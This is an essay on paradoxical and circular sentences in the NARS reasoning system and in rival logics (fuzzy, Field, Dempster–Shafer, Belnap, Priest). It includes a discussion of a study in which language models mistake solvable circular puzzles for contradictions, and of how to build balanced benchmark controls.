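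Incongruence does not identify paradoxes. Singh and Parmar prove that every consistent theory that leaves some question open has incongruent sets. For example, "the door is open" and "the door is shut" form one. Incongruence is still attractive for a system like NARS because two incompatible sentences are a familiar problem, unlike a sentence that undermines itself.

Singh and Parmar's treatment of cycles also needs correcting. They say that defining each statement in a cycle by an "if and only if" always produces an inconsistency. The truth-teller and the circle of A, B and C are both counterexamples; the truth-teller's definition, "t if and only if t", is a tautology. Because they assume otherwise, they weaken the links in every cycle to "if … then", which allows an extra pattern in which none of the statements holds. For the circle, both this pattern and the correct answer would then be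 possible, so the system could no longer conclude that A is true.

### Language models and false paradoxes

Language models have learnt from a great deal of text about the Liar, so a correct answer about it proves little. A better test uses unfamiliar self-reference. *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) tested how well models generate and evaluate self-referential statements, and most performed close to chance. Only GPT-4 was significantly above chance on every measure, and by a small margin. The models tested are now several generations old.

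Another common test is the knights-and-knaves puzzle, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily evaluation of language models, includes such puzzles. They can be written as truth-value equations, with 1 for a knight and 0 for a knave. For example, if A says "B is a knave", then a = 1 − b. Bae objects that every puzzle of this kind contains a cycle, so when a model fails, we can't tell from the score whether the cycle caused the failure or the puzzle was just hard.

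Bae's own experiment separates paradox from other self-reference. He built 144 systems of four, five or six statements, with the correct answers divided equally among "true", "false", "underdetermined" and "inconsistent". The main analysis uses 56 circular systems with exactly one consistent assignment of truth values, so "inconsistent" is always wrong. Bae calls that answer a *phantom paradox*. He compared each circular system with three controls.

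The *grounded twin* breaks every cycle by replacing some references with constants, whose values come from the unique solution. In the circle above, C's statement could become "(the constant FALSE) and (the constant TRUE)". C then becomes false in the first round, B becomes true in the second, and A becomes true in the third. The answer and most of the wording stay the same.

The *constraint twin* lists the same conditions as clauses that don't mention truth, such as "at least one of (bit A equals 0), (bit B equals 1) holds". It has the same solution, but none of its clauses refers to another.

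The *perplexity-matched control* addresses the possibility that circular prompts are just odd text. Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is under a given model. For each grounded twin, Bae prepared 13 versions with different item names and chose the one whose perplexity was closest to the circular system's.

He tested four open models: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (11 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). In the prompt, he told them to use only true and false, explained all four answers and asked for brief reasoning before the final label. On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded twins, 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins and 37.1 points more often than for the perplexity-matched controls. The table shows each model's shares, calculated from Bae's counts.

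| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded twin | "Inconsistent": constraint twin | Correct: circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% |

The gap between circular systems and grounded twins varied widely across models, with Gemma and the larger Llama accounting for most of the average. For the smaller Llama, the gap was not statistically significant, largely because that model also classified many grounded twins as inconsistent.

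The constraint twins provide the best evidence that difficulty alone does not cause the error. They were the hardest items, with 18% correct compared with 32% for the circular systems, but the models' most common wrong answer on them was "underdetermined". The perplexity comparison mostly repeats the first comparison, because the chosen control was the original grounded twin in 159 of 171 matches. Every model's perplexity was lower on the circular systems than on their grounded twins, which addresses the worry about odd text more directly.

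Bae also wrote half of the circular and grounded prompts about registers that are on or off instead of statements that are true or false. The gap between circular systems and their grounded twins was 32.1 points with registers and 29.9 with statements, so the word "true" does not trigger the error.

On the 36 circular systems with no solution, the models correctly answered "inconsistent" 64% of the time. But they gave the same answer to 43% of the circular systems that did have solutions. A benchmark that included only unsolvable systems would have overstated the models' ability to detect contradictions.

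A smaller set of 64 items tested self-reference in ordinary English. It paired self-referential sentences that settle with others that do not, keeping the correct answer the same within each pair. The rate of "inconsistent" answers was 23.4 points higher for the sentences that do not settle. Qwen labelled every Liar inconsistent and every truth-teller underdetermined, and it answered correctly for all the sentences that settle. But it also answered "inconsistent" for all eight items of the form "both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false". Such a sentence contradicts itself, so it is false, and calling it false creates no inconsistency. Qwen had confused a contradictory sentence with one that has no consistent truth value.

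That mistake limits the English result. Bae notes that the ungrounded false sentences in this set always have contradictory content. Among sentences whose correct answer was "true", the gap was only 9.4 points, and all of it came from the smaller Llama.

### Measurements inside the models

Bae also looked for the answer inside each network before the model had written anything. Earlier researchers had found that the internal states for true and false statements often differ along a consistent direction. Bae located this direction separately in each layer using 128 simple sums, half of them true, and kept only the layers where it reliably separated true from false sums in a held-back set. He then read the state at the last token of each question. He scored the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than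 guessing.

The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 across models for grounded twins, and from 0.44 to 0.51 for circular systems. Bae had expected constraint twins to behave like grounded twins, but their AUC was only 0.52 to 0.60. The models had apparently worked out the easy answers by the end of the question, but not the hard ones. An unsettled value went with a verdict of "inconsistent" mainly when the statements were about each other's truth.

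Two further predictions failed. Bae expected the late layers to keep changing their states more for circular systems, as if still revising the answer, but the pooled data showed no difference. He also expected attention (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others) to spread more widely, but it narrowed very slightly. A classifier trained on fifteen internal features of three models and tested on a fourth could pick out the circular member of each pair when the fourth was the larger Llama or Qwen. It failed on the smaller Llama and got the order backwards on Gemma. These results are all correlational, since Bae did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed. A network may also represent a value in a form that these directions miss.

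### How far the result extends

*Phantom Paradoxes* is a single preprint on small and mid-sized open models, tested in English with one prompt format. The hypothesis came from a small pilot, although Bae fixed the behavioural tests before collecting the main responses. When he reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers kept the same label, but the gap between circular and grounded systems remained, at 30.5 points compared with 27.3 in the batched run of the same prompts.

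It is not known whether frontier models make the same mistake. Bae did not test closed models or models specialised for reasoning, and there appears to be no published test of a frontier model on circular systems with one solution. Qwen was the most accurate of the models he tested and showed one of the two smallest effects, so the error may shrink or disappear in stronger models.

The evidence on frontier models comes from tests that ask for ratings instead of solutions. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) had five models rate "This sentence is false" for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, each from 0 to 1. Claude gave 0.5, 1 and 0.5 in all five repetitions, and DeepSeek gave 0.5 for all three. Llama always gave 0, 1 and 0, and Mistral did so four times out of five. Qwen's ratings changed between repetitions. The models that answered 0, 1 and 0 gave almost the same ratings to statements whose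 truth is merely unknown, so a reader could not use those ratings alone to tell a paradox from a gap in the model's knowledge.

*Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, used similar ratings with six frontier model families and 110 items. It looked for cases where a model's ratings of a statement's truth and falsity added up to more than 1. This happened in 22.3% of ratings for ethical conflicts and 4.6% of the rest, but the data could not separate ethical conflicts from logical paradoxes. The pattern vanished when the researchers removed the special terminology from the prompt, so such ratings depend heavily on how the question is worded.

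Maikel Leyva's calibration protocol, in the 2026 preprint *Before Reading a "Neither" or a "Both"*, addresses the same problem for yes-or-no answers. It applies to *bilateral* questioning, which Allen (2025) uses to check facts in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. The model answers separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. Two yeses suggest that the claim is both true and false, and two noes suggest that it is neither. According to Bae, Leyva's protocol tests whether such answers, including answers about the Liar, can be interpreted this way. The caution makes sense because a model without enough information to judge the claim would also answer no twice.

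### Controls for a fair test

ParaSuite, a 2026 benchmark by Bin Chen and colleagues, tests whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. That is a useful skill, but Bae's results show why a test of it needs items without a contradiction. A model that answers "paradox" whenever truth refers to truth would otherwise score well. A balanced set would contain at least these items:

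| Item | Correct answer | What a wrong answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with no solution | Inconsistent | The model misses a real contradiction |
| Circle with two solutions | Underdetermined | It picks a value without grounds |
| Circle with one solution | True or false | It takes the circle itself for a contradiction |
| Grounded twin | Same as the one-solution circle | It has trouble with the wording or the basic logic |
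| Constraint twin | Same as the one-solution circle | It cannot carry out the search |

The scoring should report how often a model answers "inconsistent" as well as how often it is right. In Bae's study, restating circular systems as constraints removed most of the phantom paradoxes, but it also lowered accuracy and cut the detection of real contradictions from 64% to 16%. Someone who counted only phantom paradoxes would have called this an improvement. For rules or specifications that refer to one another, Bae advises restating them as constraints and passing them to an external solver instead of relying on the model alone.

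Both the grounded and the ungrounded items need to include sentences with contradictory content, because that content, rather than circularity, may have caused Qwen's errors in English. The test also needs to be run repeatedly, because many labels changed between batches.

The same items could also test a NARS implementation. A tester would enter the reports of who said what, give the system time to work, and then ask about C. A system that had found the circle's solution would judge C's statement to be false, with a confidence above zero.

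## Why a Liar sentence gets no evidence

Searching for consistent truth values gets nowhere with a Liar sentence, because it has none. Wang's reason for giving it zero confidence does not depend on such a search. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he argues only that the system's experience cannot support a sentence of this kind. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The confidence of a statement depends only on how much evidence the system has about it.
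2. All evidence comes from the system's experience.
3. Experience supplies no evidence for a Liar sentence.
4. Experience supplies no evidence against a Liar sentence.

The total evidence w is then 0, and so is the confidence, w/(w + k).

Wang does not state premise 4, but the argument fails without it. A statement with no positive evidence can still have high confidence, as "snow is green" does, because negative evidence raises confidence as much as positive evidence does. If experience provided only negative evidence about the Liar sentence, NARS would confidently judge the sentence false.

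Premise 1 is Wang's definition of confidence. Premise 2 follows from his view of belief. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) describes a system's beliefs as summaries of its experience that are always open to revision. Wang's course notes, *NARS as an AGI*, count both input and derived information as evidence. But a conclusion's evidence can only come from its premises, so every chain of reasoning has to start from an input.

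That leaves premises 3 and 4. We can easily describe an observation that would support "ravens are black" and one that would count against it. But anything that showed the Liar sentence to be true would also show it to be false.

### The evidence equations

This can be written as a pair of equations. They are an illustration and do not come from Wang. Let L be the sentence "L is false", and make two assumptions. Evidence for L is evidence for what L states, namely that L is false. And evidence that L is false is evidence against L, in the same amount. The second assumption matches the negation rule in the 2010 specification, where Wang obtains the truth value of "not S" by swapping the positive and negative evidence for S. Then

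$$w^+(L) = w^+(L \text{ is false}) = w^-(L)$$

$$w^-(L) = w^-(L \text{ is false}) = w^+(L)$$

Both equations set the positive and negative evidence equal. One unit of each satisfies this, and so do nine of each or none at all. If there is any evidence, the frequency must be 0.5. But the equations do not restrict the amount of evidence, so they do not restrict the confidence, which is what Wang's claim is about.

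Zero is the least of these solutions, and premise 2 is the reason to choose it. Nine units of evidence for the sentence and nine against would also be stable, but the equations only pass evidence back and forth, so those eighteen units would have to come from somewhere else. A system that starts with no evidence and adds only what its inputs supply stays at zero. Kripke's least fixed point rests on the same idea, since it contains only the truth values that the procedure had to assign.

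Wang's counting formulas don't solve this problem, even though they give every statement about familiar terms at least two units of evidence. L, taken as a special case of L, supports "L is false" only if L is false, so the system would have to settle whether L is false before it could count the evidence.

The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", is even less constrained. Its equations are w⁺ = w⁺ and w⁻ = w⁻, which every pair of amounts satisfies, including nine for and none against. As with the Liar, requiring evidence to come from experience makes both amounts zero. A confidence of 0 therefore does not distinguish a paradoxical sentence from a merely underdetermined one.

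The demand does not penalise self-reference as such. Take "this sentence is false, and snow is green", which is false because of its second half. The specification gives a conjunction the truth value

$$f = f_1 f_2$$

$$c = 1 - \big(1 - (1-f_1)c_1\big)\big(1 - (1-f_2)c_2\big) + f_1 c_1 f_2 c_2$$

If the self-referential half is at the limit c₁ = 0 and the other half, "snow is green", is ⟨0, 0.9⟩, the conjunction is ⟨0, 0.9⟩, whatever f₁ is. If the second half is instead "snow is white", at ⟨1, 0.9⟩, the conjunction's confidence c is 0. Both results match the strong Kleene table for "and".

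### Whether the derivation is itself evidence

A logician could object to premise 4 on the grounds that the paradox contains a proof. In classical logic, if L implies its own negation, then L is false, so half of the derivation refutes L, and the other half proves L in the same way. One might expect an adaptive system to treat such arguments as some sort of evidence.

Neither half of the Liar derivation, "if L then not L" or "if not L then L", is available as a premise in NARS, because its "if … then" works differently. According to the specification, an observation supports "if A then B" when A and B are both true, counts against it when A is true and B is false, and is irrelevant when A is false. An observation could therefore support "if L then not L" only if L and its negation were both true. Wang also gives a theorem that "if A then not B" is equivalent to the negation of "if A then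 B". This makes "if L then not L" equivalent to the negation of "if L then L", which is always true. The same reasoning applies to "if not L then L".

A Liar sentence that uses a learnt word for "false" avoids this theorem, and the system can hold the belief "L if and only if L is false". That belief gives no evidence about L, because the system can't draw a conclusion from it without a separate belief about either L or "L is false".

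### Evidential bases

Once the system has such a belief, it could use L to argue against L and then count the result as new evidence. Wang guards against this by having the system record where each belief came from. The *evidential base* of a truth value is the set of input sentences from which the system derived it. The base of an input sentence contains only that sentence, and the base of a conclusion combines the bases of its premises.

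The system checks these bases in two places. An ordinary inference rule may not combine two premises that have an input in common. If two judgments about the same statement have overlapping bases, the revision rule may not pool them, and the system uses the *choice rule* to pick one instead. In his 2001 paper, Wang rejects the alternative of subtracting the shared part and pooling the rest, because a system with limited resources cannot work out how much each input contributed to a truth value.

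Suppose a user enters three judgments and leaves the confidence at its default of 0.9:

- input 1: L
- input 2: L if and only if "L is false"
- input 3: "L is false" if and only if not L

The rule for drawing a conclusion from an equivalence multiplies the two confidences when both frequencies are 1. NARS could then reason as follows.

| Judgment | Truth value | Evidential base |
|---|---|---|
| L | ⟨1, 0.9⟩ | 1 |
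| "L is false" | ⟨1, 0.81⟩ | 1, 2 |
| Not L | ⟨1, 0.73⟩ | 1, 2, 3 |
| L | ⟨0, 0.73⟩ | 1, 2, 3 |

(Inputs 2 and 3 together also imply "L if and only if not L", which the logic treats as false, but NARS tolerates inconsistent beliefs.)

The system now has two conflicting judgments about L, which it cannot pool because both rest on input 1. In the specification, the choice rule picks the judgment with the higher confidence, the original ⟨1, 0.9⟩. Wang and colleagues describe the rule slightly differently, as a preference for more positive and less negative evidence, but the result here is the same. The system keeps the other judgment too. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) states that a concept can store several beliefs with the same content as long as their evidential bases differ.

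As Wang intends, the check prevents the Liar sentence from generating evidence about itself. But it also prevents the paradox from weakening what the user asserted, so L keeps its confidence of 0.9, which is far from zero.

### What happens if the check fails

The check is imperfect because NARS has limited memory. Each belief carries a *stamp*, a list of the serial numbers of its inputs, and the list has a maximum length. When two premises produce a conclusion, the system interleaves their stamps and drops whatever does not fit. With a maximum of four, the stamps 1-2-3-4 and 5-6-7-8 would give 1-5-2-6. A later belief based on input 3 would then look independent of this conclusion. Wang accepts that the system may miss some overlaps between beliefs derived from many inputs.

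If the system missed an overlap in the evidence for a Liar sentence L, it would count the user's assertion twice, once for L and once against it. If all nine positive units of the default judgment came back as negative units and the system pooled them with the originals, the frequency would fall to 0.5 and the confidence would rise to 18/19, or about 0.95, without any new evidence.

At most nine units of evidence could come back to L. In the example above, the confidence had dropped to 0.73 by the time the argument returned to L, so only 2.7 units came back. The table shows what Wang's formulas give in both cases if the system wrongly pools the result after every pass.

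| Passes | Full return: f | Full return: c | Discounted return: f | Discounted return: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Discounting slows the process but doesn't stop it. The frequency drifts toward 0.5 and the confidence keeps rising, so a designer should look for this pattern. The pattern alone doesn't prove an error, because it also occurs in beliefs about a fair coin and in beliefs that two users honestly disagree about. In those cases, though, each rise in confidence comes with a new input. If the confidence rises without new input, the system is counting old evidence again.

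There appears to be no published run of NARS on a Liar sentence, so nobody has shown that an implementation behaves as these calculations predict. Such a run would not be hard to inspect, because the applet documented in *User's Guide of the NARS Applet* (Wang, 2006) has a window that displays the concept, task and belief selected at each inference step, along with any new tasks.

### Testimony

The three-input example is also an objection to premise 3. The user asserted L, the assertion became part of the system's experience, and the system gave L a confidence of 0.9. This is not specific to one implementation, since the code for a Prolog version of NARS on the SWI-Prolog website has the same default. Each occurrence of a sentence in the input also gets its own evidential base, so entering L twice gives it eighteen units of positive evidence and raises its confidence to 0.95.

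In the simplest version of NARS, all experience is a stream of sentences, and the system's beliefs about ravens come from that stream too. Wang therefore cannot reply that testimony is not evidence, and he needs another reason to treat the Liar sentence differently.

His own interpretation of confidence suggests one. A confidence of 0.9 means that the system believes a statement as strongly as if it had found nine pieces of ideal evidence. When a user enters "ravens are black ⟨1, 0.9⟩", we know what those nine pieces would be, even if nobody has looked at nine ravens. A confidence of 0.9 for L would be in the right format, but it would summarise observations that nobody could make.

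This is a good reason for a designer to reject the value, but NARS does not reject it on its own. It accepts an input's truth value without checking whether ideal evidence for that input is possible. Something else has to lower the confidence, and there are two candidates.

The system could store the input as a report, "the user asserted L", which leaves L itself without a truth value. That helps only until the system starts reasoning about how reliable the user is. Suppose it has learnt that the user's assertions are true, with a value of ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩, and that L is one of them, with ⟨1, 0.9⟩. The deduction rule multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency and all four numbers to get the new confidence, so "L is true" receives ⟨0.9, 0.73⟩. If most of the user's assertions were false, the same inference would support "L is false".

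This is a more serious difficulty than direct assertion, because NARS makes this kind of inference all the time and needs to. The evidence also comes from real experience, though with other sentences, whose truth somebody could check. A careful system would learn a narrower generalisation, perhaps that the user is reliable about matters that can be checked. But until NARS learned that restriction, L would have a confidence well above zero.

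**Doubting the belief.** The system could instead use the doubt operation to lower its confidence in L. This operation is included by Wang and colleagues because a belief's evidence otherwise only accumulates, so its confidence never falls. Lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 would discard eight of L's nine units of evidence, and lowering it to 0.1 would leave about a ninth of a unit.

The operation is less precise than these figures, because operations of this kind in *A General Theory of Intelligence* use relative terms such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers. The system also has to learn when to use its mental operations, just as it learns when opening a door is useful. To doubt L for the right reason, it would first have to recognise L as paradoxical, for example by finding that no assignment of truth values is consistent. The low confidence would then result from the system's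 own analysis. That may be a sensible policy, but it differs from Wang's explanation, in which the confidence is zero because experience provides no evidence about L.

### Sentences that are paradoxical by accident

Some paradoxical sentences have plenty of ordinary evidence. Kripke's example of Nixon and Jones showed that a sentence can be harmless or paradoxical depending on the facts. A reasoning system could produce a similar case on its own by reviewing its work and concluding, "Most of what I concluded today is false."

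This sentence is itself one of today's conclusions. Say there are ten others. If six or more of them are false, the sentence is true, since at least six of the eleven conclusions are false. If four or fewer are false, the sentence is false, and counting it brings the number of false conclusions to five at most, which is still not a majority. The trouble comes when exactly five are false. If the sentence is true, only five of the eleven are false, so it is false. If it is false, six of the eleven are false, so it is true. (With an odd number of other conclusions, the paradox arises when the false ones outnumber the true ones by one.)

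Suppose the system checks the ten conclusions one at a time, and the first five turn out to be false. "Today's conclusions are false" then has five positive units and a truth value of ⟨1, 0.83⟩. At this stage, the evidence makes it reasonable to believe that "most of them are false". Then the other five turn out to be true. The generalisation now has ten units of evidence and a truth value of ⟨0.5, 0.91⟩, and the same experience has made the sentence about "most" paradoxical.

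Wang's claim that paradoxical statements "cannot get any evidential support" is therefore too broad. It fits sentences like L, which are paradoxical regardless of the facts. When the paradox depends on the facts, the system may form a well-supported belief long before it can detect the problem, and would have to withdraw that belief later. Revision would not remove the belief, because none of the evidence for it was mistaken. The system would need the doubt operation again, or some other way to retract the belief.

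Wang could reply that NARS has an advantage here because it can do without the word "most". The judgment "today's conclusions are false ⟨0.5, 0.91⟩" already records how many of them failed, and the system can use that figure to plan its next check. Counting the generalisation as an eleventh case would move the frequency only to 0.45 or 0.55. The paradox depends on a sharp threshold at one half, where a single case can reverse the verdict. But Narsese can still express the sentence with the threshold in it, even if NARS has less use for such sentences.

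Statements about the system's own confidence also escape premises 3 and 4, because the system can get evidence about them by observing itself.

### Zero and the open interval

Wang assigns a Liar sentence zero confidence, but NARS cannot store that value because a confidence in the system must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The applet's guide gives the same range for user input, so users cannot enter a Liar sentence with zero confidence either.

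According to the specification, null evidence also "does not need to be actually represented in the system", which favours reading "confidence 0" as the absence of judgment. If a user defines L but never asserts it, and the system has no beliefs about the reliability of whoever wrote it, then the concept for L contains no belief about whether L holds. An observer can describe that as a confidence of 0. The four premises fit this case well.

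They fit less well once L has been asserted, because the system then stores a judgment, and the doubt operation can reduce its confidence but not to zero. When the system pools evidence, a very small confidence works almost like none. A judgment of ⟨1, 0.01⟩ carries about a hundredth of a unit of evidence and would hardly affect anything it was combined with. But when somebody asks whether L is true, the choice rule compares the available candidates and has no minimum standard, so if ⟨1, 0.01⟩ is the only judgment about L, it is the best answer the system has.

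Without a judgment, the concept for L would also look the same whether the system had shown that L was paradoxical or had never considered the question. To keep the result of its analysis, the system would have to store another belief, "L is paradoxical", with evidence and a confidence above zero.

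## Other values a Liar sentence could be given

A system could give a Liar sentence L a value that marks it as paradoxical, instead of storing a separate belief that it is. Logicians have proposed several such values, which differ in what a system may infer from L and in whether it can tell a paradox from a fact it has not learnt yet. For example, suppose nobody has counted the beans in a sealed jar. "The number of beans is even" is an ordinary unknown fact, since it is either true or false and counting the beans would settle which.

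### Half true

In fuzzy logic, truth comes in degrees from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), so the Liar's equation x = 1 − x has the solution 0.5. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, proposed this value in 1979. Vezerides and Kehagias (2018), in *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, extend the idea to any finite collection of sentences about one another's truth. If a sentence claims that B has degree b, they give it the degree

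$$1 - |\mathrm{Tr}(B) - b|$$

where Tr(B) is B's actual degree, so a near miss is nearly true. The Liar claims degree 0 for itself, which gives x = 1 − |x − 0| = 1 − x.

They prove that every such collection has at least one consistent assignment of degrees, provided that "and", "or" and "not" are continuous, so that a small change in the inputs never makes the result jump. A graph shows why this holds for a single sentence. The horizontal axis is the degree we suppose the sentence has, and the vertical axis is the degree its content would then have. The curve crosses the unit square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two degrees are equal. For several sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result in higher dimensions.

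A second result applies when "and" takes the smaller of two degrees of truth, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If the sentences only describe one another as true or false, without mentioning degrees in between, then assigning 0.5 to every sentence is always consistent.

One of their examples has three sentences:

- Sentence 1: sentence 2 is true and sentence 3 is false.
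- Sentence 2: sentence 1 is true and sentence 3 is false.
- Sentence 3: sentence 1 is false.

The equations are

$$x_1 = \min(x_2,\, 1 - x_3) \qquad x_2 = \min(x_1,\, 1 - x_3) \qquad x_3 = 1 - x_1$$

The third equation gives 1 − x₃ = x₁. The second then becomes x₂ = x₁, and the first holds automatically, so every triple (β, β, 1 − β) is a solution, from (0, 0, 1) through the midpoint (½, ½, ½) to (1, 1, 0). But fuzzy logicians also use a version of "and" that multiplies the two degrees. The same sentences then give x₂ = x₁² and x₁ = x₁³, and the midpoint is no longer a solution; only (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) remain.

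The way "and" is calculated also matters for the circle of A, B and C, which has exactly one solution when every statement is simply true or false. If "and" takes the minimum, the circle's equations accept every triple (a, a, 1 − a) with a at least 0.5, so the system can no longer determine the correct answer. If "and" multiplies the values, the equations reduce to (1 − a)² = 0, and the only solution is the correct answer, (1, 1, 0).

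The continuity condition excludes the strict reading of "this sentence is not true", on which the sentence has degree 1 if it is less than completely true and degree 0 otherwise. No degree is consistent with that, because degree 1 leads to 0 and every other degree leads to 1. Vezerides and Kehagias reject the strict reading because it would count a sentence of degree 0.99999 as fully untrue. They use |x − 1| instead, which gives 0.5 again. However, "not completely true" is intelligible, and the paradox returns in any language that can express it. Logicians use the term *revenge* for a new paradox that can be stated with the categories meant to solve the old one.

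Calling L half true also differs from calling it unknown, just as a glass can be known to be half full. In NARS terms, the fuzzy answer sets the frequency at 0.5 but leaves the amount of evidence unspecified, whereas Wang sets the amount of evidence at zero and leaves the frequency undefined. The fuzzy value also makes L a poor premise. Under the minimum and maximum rules, the contradiction "L and not L" has degree 0.5, the same as "L or not L", which is a law of logic.

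### Rejecting the Liar and its negation

Hartry Field (*Saving Truth from Paradox*, 2008) works with degrees of belief instead of degrees of truth. In ordinary probability, a degree of belief of 0 in a sentence means a degree of 1 in its negation. Field allows the two degrees to sum to less than 1, and he assigns 0 to both the Liar sentence L and its negation.

Capture and release make L equivalent to its own negation, so L and not-L each imply the contradiction "L and not-L". A contradiction deserves no belief, and a premise can't deserve more belief than its consequences, so L and not-L both get 0. "L or not-L" also gets 0, because each half leads to the same contradiction.

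Field therefore rejects excluded middle for L. He does not accept its negation, because "not (L or not L)" is equivalent to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes rejecting a claim from accepting its negation for theories of this kind. Field must also restrict reductio, because otherwise the step from L to not-L would prove not-L outright. For the beans, excluded middle holds and the two degrees of belief sum to 1. Someone with no reason to favour either answer might give each 0.5.

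A degree of belief of 0 is a firm judgment based on a proof, and no observation should change it, whereas a confidence of 0 is the least firm state in NARS, since any new observation could change it.

The difference would show up in bets. Suppose a bet on L and a bet on not-L each cost 0.3 and pay 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. A system that valued bets by e would price each at 0.5, buy both and expect a profit of 0.4. This is sound for the beans, because one of the two bets must win, but nobody could ever establish that either bet on the Liar had won, so the system would lose 0.6. Field's reasoner would pay nothing for either bet. NARS can't reproduce this attitude with e, because negation swaps positive and negative evidence, which makes the expectations of a sentence and its negation always sum to 1.

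Field's answer requires a complex theory. The three-valued logic behind Kripke's procedure has no satisfactory "if … then", because even "if A then A" fails when A has no value. Field adds a new conditional to repair this, and its construction is elaborate. He also can't assert within his theory that L is not true, since that is what L states. He instead defines a "determinately" operator, which lets him say that L is not determinately true. But describing the status of "this sentence is not determinately true" requires a stronger operator, and he ends up with infinitely many.

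### Ignorance in Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory also allows zero belief in both a sentence and its negation, but there the zeros represent ignorance. A reasoner has one unit of belief to distribute, and may assign part of it to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. A reasoner with no information about the beans assigns the whole unit to the set "even or odd". Belief in "even" and belief in "odd" are then both 0, while belief in "even or odd" is 1.

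Wang's numbers fit this scheme closely. Assign

$$\frac{w^+}{w+k} \text{ to L} \qquad \frac{w^-}{w+k} \text{ to not-L} \qquad \frac{k}{w+k} \text{ to "L or not L"}$$

The uncommitted share is 1 − c. Wang's range for the near-future frequency runs from belief in L to 1 minus belief in not-L. If there is no evidence for or against L, the uncommitted share is 1.

The two systems also give the same result in some cases of pooling. Dempster's rule multiplies the shares from two sources, discards combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. For the conflicting judgments ⟨1, 0.9⟩ and ⟨0, 0.9⟩, this gives 9/19 to each side and leaves 1/19 uncommitted, as NARS revision does with k = 1. The results differ when the sources agree. Two judgments of ⟨1, 0.9⟩ leave 1/100 uncommitted under Dempster's rule and 1/19 in NARS. In both systems, pooling a judgment with one that has no evidence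 leaves the first unchanged.

Dempster–Shafer theory therefore closely resembles zero confidence, and it too gives the Liar and the beans the same value. Its disadvantage is that, because its possibilities are classical, it assigns belief 1 to "L or not L", which is the first step of the paradox. NARS avoids this step because its rule for "and" gives "L and not L" a confidence of 0 when neither half has any evidence, and negating the result leaves the confidence at 0.

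### Neither and both

In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap proposed four truth values for a computer that collects reports from several sources. For each sentence, the computer records whether any source has called it true and whether any has called it false:

| Value | Told true | Told false |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Belnap ranks the four values in two ways. The truth ranking puts "false" lowest and "true" highest, with "neither" and "both" in between, unranked against each other. The information ranking puts "neither" lowest and "both" highest, with "true" and "false" in between. This second ranking lets the computer distinguish a lack of information from conflicting information.

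Negation swaps the two columns. The Liar's value must stay the same after the swap, so it can only be "neither" or "both". This condition is the yes-or-no version of the earlier equations, which required equal amounts of evidence for and against L. Of the two solutions, "neither" contains less information and corresponds to Wang's zero. All four values work for the truth-teller.

Graham Priest is the best-known advocate of "both". According to the encyclopedia, he starts from the view that truth is the aim of assertion, and argues that this supports both the T-schema ("A is true if and only if A") and excluded middle. Together they imply that L is both true and not true. Priest accepts that conclusion but rejects explosion, so the contradiction doesn't imply every other sentence. Logics without explosion are called *paraconsistent*. Unlike a defender of gaps, he can state L's status in the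 language that contains L.

Capture and release complicate the contrast between gaps and contradictions, though. To call L neither true nor false is to claim that L is not true and that not-L is not true. The first claim is equivalent to L, and therefore to "L is true". The second is equivalent to "not-L is true". Calling L neither true nor false is therefore formally equivalent to calling it both, as the encyclopedia notes. The difference between the two camps is that a careful gap theorist rejects both descriptions, while a follower of Priest can accept both.

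A reasoning system that uses Priest's logic can't make some everyday inferences. From "L or the number of beans in the jar is even" and "not L", one would normally infer that the number is even. But if L is both true and false, both premises are true even when the number is odd, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The system can still reason by elimination when it knows that the eliminated sentence is false and not also true, but whether this approach can adequately express "false and not also true" is disputed. Curry's sentence, "if this sentence is true, then 1 = 0", may need separate treatment.

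Belnap's tables also give some odd results. If L is "both" and "the number of beans is even" is "neither", then joining the two with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. A user who took these results literally might think the computer had learnt something about the beans.

### From four values to confidence

*Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (Goertzel, 2021) derives truth values very like Wang's two-number ones from four-valued ones. The derivation is intended for Probabilistic Logic Networks, the uncertain reasoning component of the OpenCog AI framework.

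The derivation starts with N tiny hypothetical situations, each containing one positive observation of a statement, one negative observation, both or neither. Averaging over the situations gives (n⁺/N, n⁻/N), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative observations. Multiplying by N gives (n⁺, n⁻). Wang's formulas for frequency and confidence then give the statement's strength and confidence.

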